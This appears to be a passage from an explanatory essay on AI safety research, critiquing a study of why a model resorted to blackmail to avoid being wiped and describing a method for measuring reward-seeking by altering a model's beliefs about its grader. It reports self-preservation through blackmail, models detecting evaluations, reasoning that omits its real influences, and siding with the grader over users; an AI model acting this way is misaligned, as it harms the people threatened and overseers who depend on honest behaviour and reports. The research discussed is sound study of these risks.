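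In a related experiment, researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, keeping each résumé the same but changing the name to suggest a different sex and ethnicity. Reasoning about such decisions almost never mentions these characteristics. But in a statistical analysis of eight résumés, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. Although the analysis is correlational, it is consistent with the results of the hint experiment. In both experiments, the reasoning in a single transcript would look plausible, and the researchers saw the influence only when they compared many texts across two versions of the prompt.

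### What the blackmail result leaves open

These experiments also limit what the blackmail study can prove. If an unmentioned hint can steer an answer through dozens of harmless-looking sentences, an unmentioned concern for survival could steer a decision in the same way. Removing "My survival takes precedence" would then have no effect, because the sentence only reports an influence that also acts through the others. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the result a null finding and noting that their measures do not capture the model's internal representations. They argue that a decision this complicated probably needs some written reasoning, so a goal that drove it should leave a trace there. That is plausible, but the traces could be as scattered as those of the hints.

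The similarity measure is also a problem. A new sentence counts as different if its similarity to the original, according to a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, is below the median. Because this cutoff is relative, a reworded version of the same thought can count as different. "I must prevent the wipe" and "My survival takes precedence", for example, express much the same concern in different words. If such rewordings are counted as different, the concern is still present in continuations that supposedly lack it, and its measured effect is too small.

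The bias may go the other way for planning sentences. The paper's example of a plan is an email telling the executive that his affair will come out. A continuation without any similar sentence can hardly end in blackmail, so the high score partly results from how it is measured. The score shows that the model writes down its plan before acting on it, but it is little evidence of why the model made the plan. Keeping only the continuations in which an idea never returns also selects unusual ones, which may differ from the rest in other ways. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way, since a model can threaten someone without writing about its own survival.

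Models both labelled the sentences and classified the responses. If a model confuses two categories at random, differences between outcome distributions look smaller. This can help produce a null result, though it should also weaken the scores for plans. Merging the six categories into two, blackmail and everything else, would show whether the finding depends on fine distinctions.

The prompt includes an instruction to analyse what the situation implies for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The model may have written some of the sentences about survival just to follow that instruction, which would explain why they are so easy to remove. All 80 transcripts ended in blackmail, so the study doesn't show what prevents blackmail in transcripts without it.

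Other evidence suggests causes that sentence-level resampling would miss. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces the behaviour in its own models to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. On that account, the model is continuing a familiar story that the scenario resembles. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic researchers also found an internal pattern in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled "desperation", that rose under pressure and made blackmail more likely. Such a pattern could affect all of the model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it.

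The model may also behave differently in real situations than it does in the scenario. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, reports that in scenarios of this kind the model often said it was being tested. Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency, so it left out the full results. Resampling such a transcript a thousand times wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only estimate more precisely what the model does when it recognises a test.

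Researchers could test self-preservation more directly by removing the planned wipe from the prompt, or by changing the prompt so that the company wipes some other system, and comparing the rates of blackmail. If the rate stayed the same, the model's concern for its own survival would be a poor explanation, whatever reasons the model wrote. If the rate fell, they would still have to find out whether the model was protecting itself, protecting its assigned work or following the plot of a story.

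### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some different goals lead to the same behaviour on almost every ordinary prompt. A model with the goal of helping its users and a model with the goal of getting a high score from its grader will both write good code, because graders mostly reward what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) distinguishes these goals by changing the model's beliefs about its grader and its users.

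The researchers make the model's beliefs contrastive, so that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another. Changing only the belief about the grader would leave the model's motive unclear. In their example, a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a more compact way of writing a for-loop, and starts to write more of them. It may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to please them.

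The numbers in the next table are invented. They give the share of each model's programs that contain a comprehension, for three models that behave identically before the experiment.

| Model | Before | Belief: grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Belief: grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | 60% | 85% | 30% |
| Serves its users | 60% | 30% | 85% |
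| Writes from habit | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The three models differ in the direction their outcome distributions move when the belief changes. Resampling the original prompt would not reveal this difference, because it would give 60% for all three, and more samples would only make that figure more precise. Resampling their reasoning might not reveal it either, because none of them has to mention a grader.

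The researchers instil a belief by training the model further on artificial documents that treat it as fact. Because the belief is then in the model's weights, the test prompt can be an ordinary request for code. This avoids much of the problem with the blackmail scenario, where the prompt can reveal that it is a test. Højmark and colleagues suggest the same approach for other dispositions that are hard to measure because models recognise evaluations.

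They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader against the users or developers. Getting better at absorbing the documents would not by itself explain this trend, because it would also make a model that served its users side with them more often. The result is good evidence that this training run strengthened a disposition to do what the grader rewards. It is weaker evidence about released models, which also go through safety training.

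The experiment separates reward-seeking from following users' wishes and from habit, but each of these categories covers several possible motives. A model might treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, or seek it because high scores protect some other goal from further training. A model with either motive would side with the grader under either pair of beliefs. Distinguishing the two would take a further test, such as one in which the model believes that high scores lead to more retraining. The experiment also depends on the documents changing what the model believes. If a model's behaviour stays the same, it may be acting from habit or it may not have learned the new belief, so the researchers need to check separately that it has.
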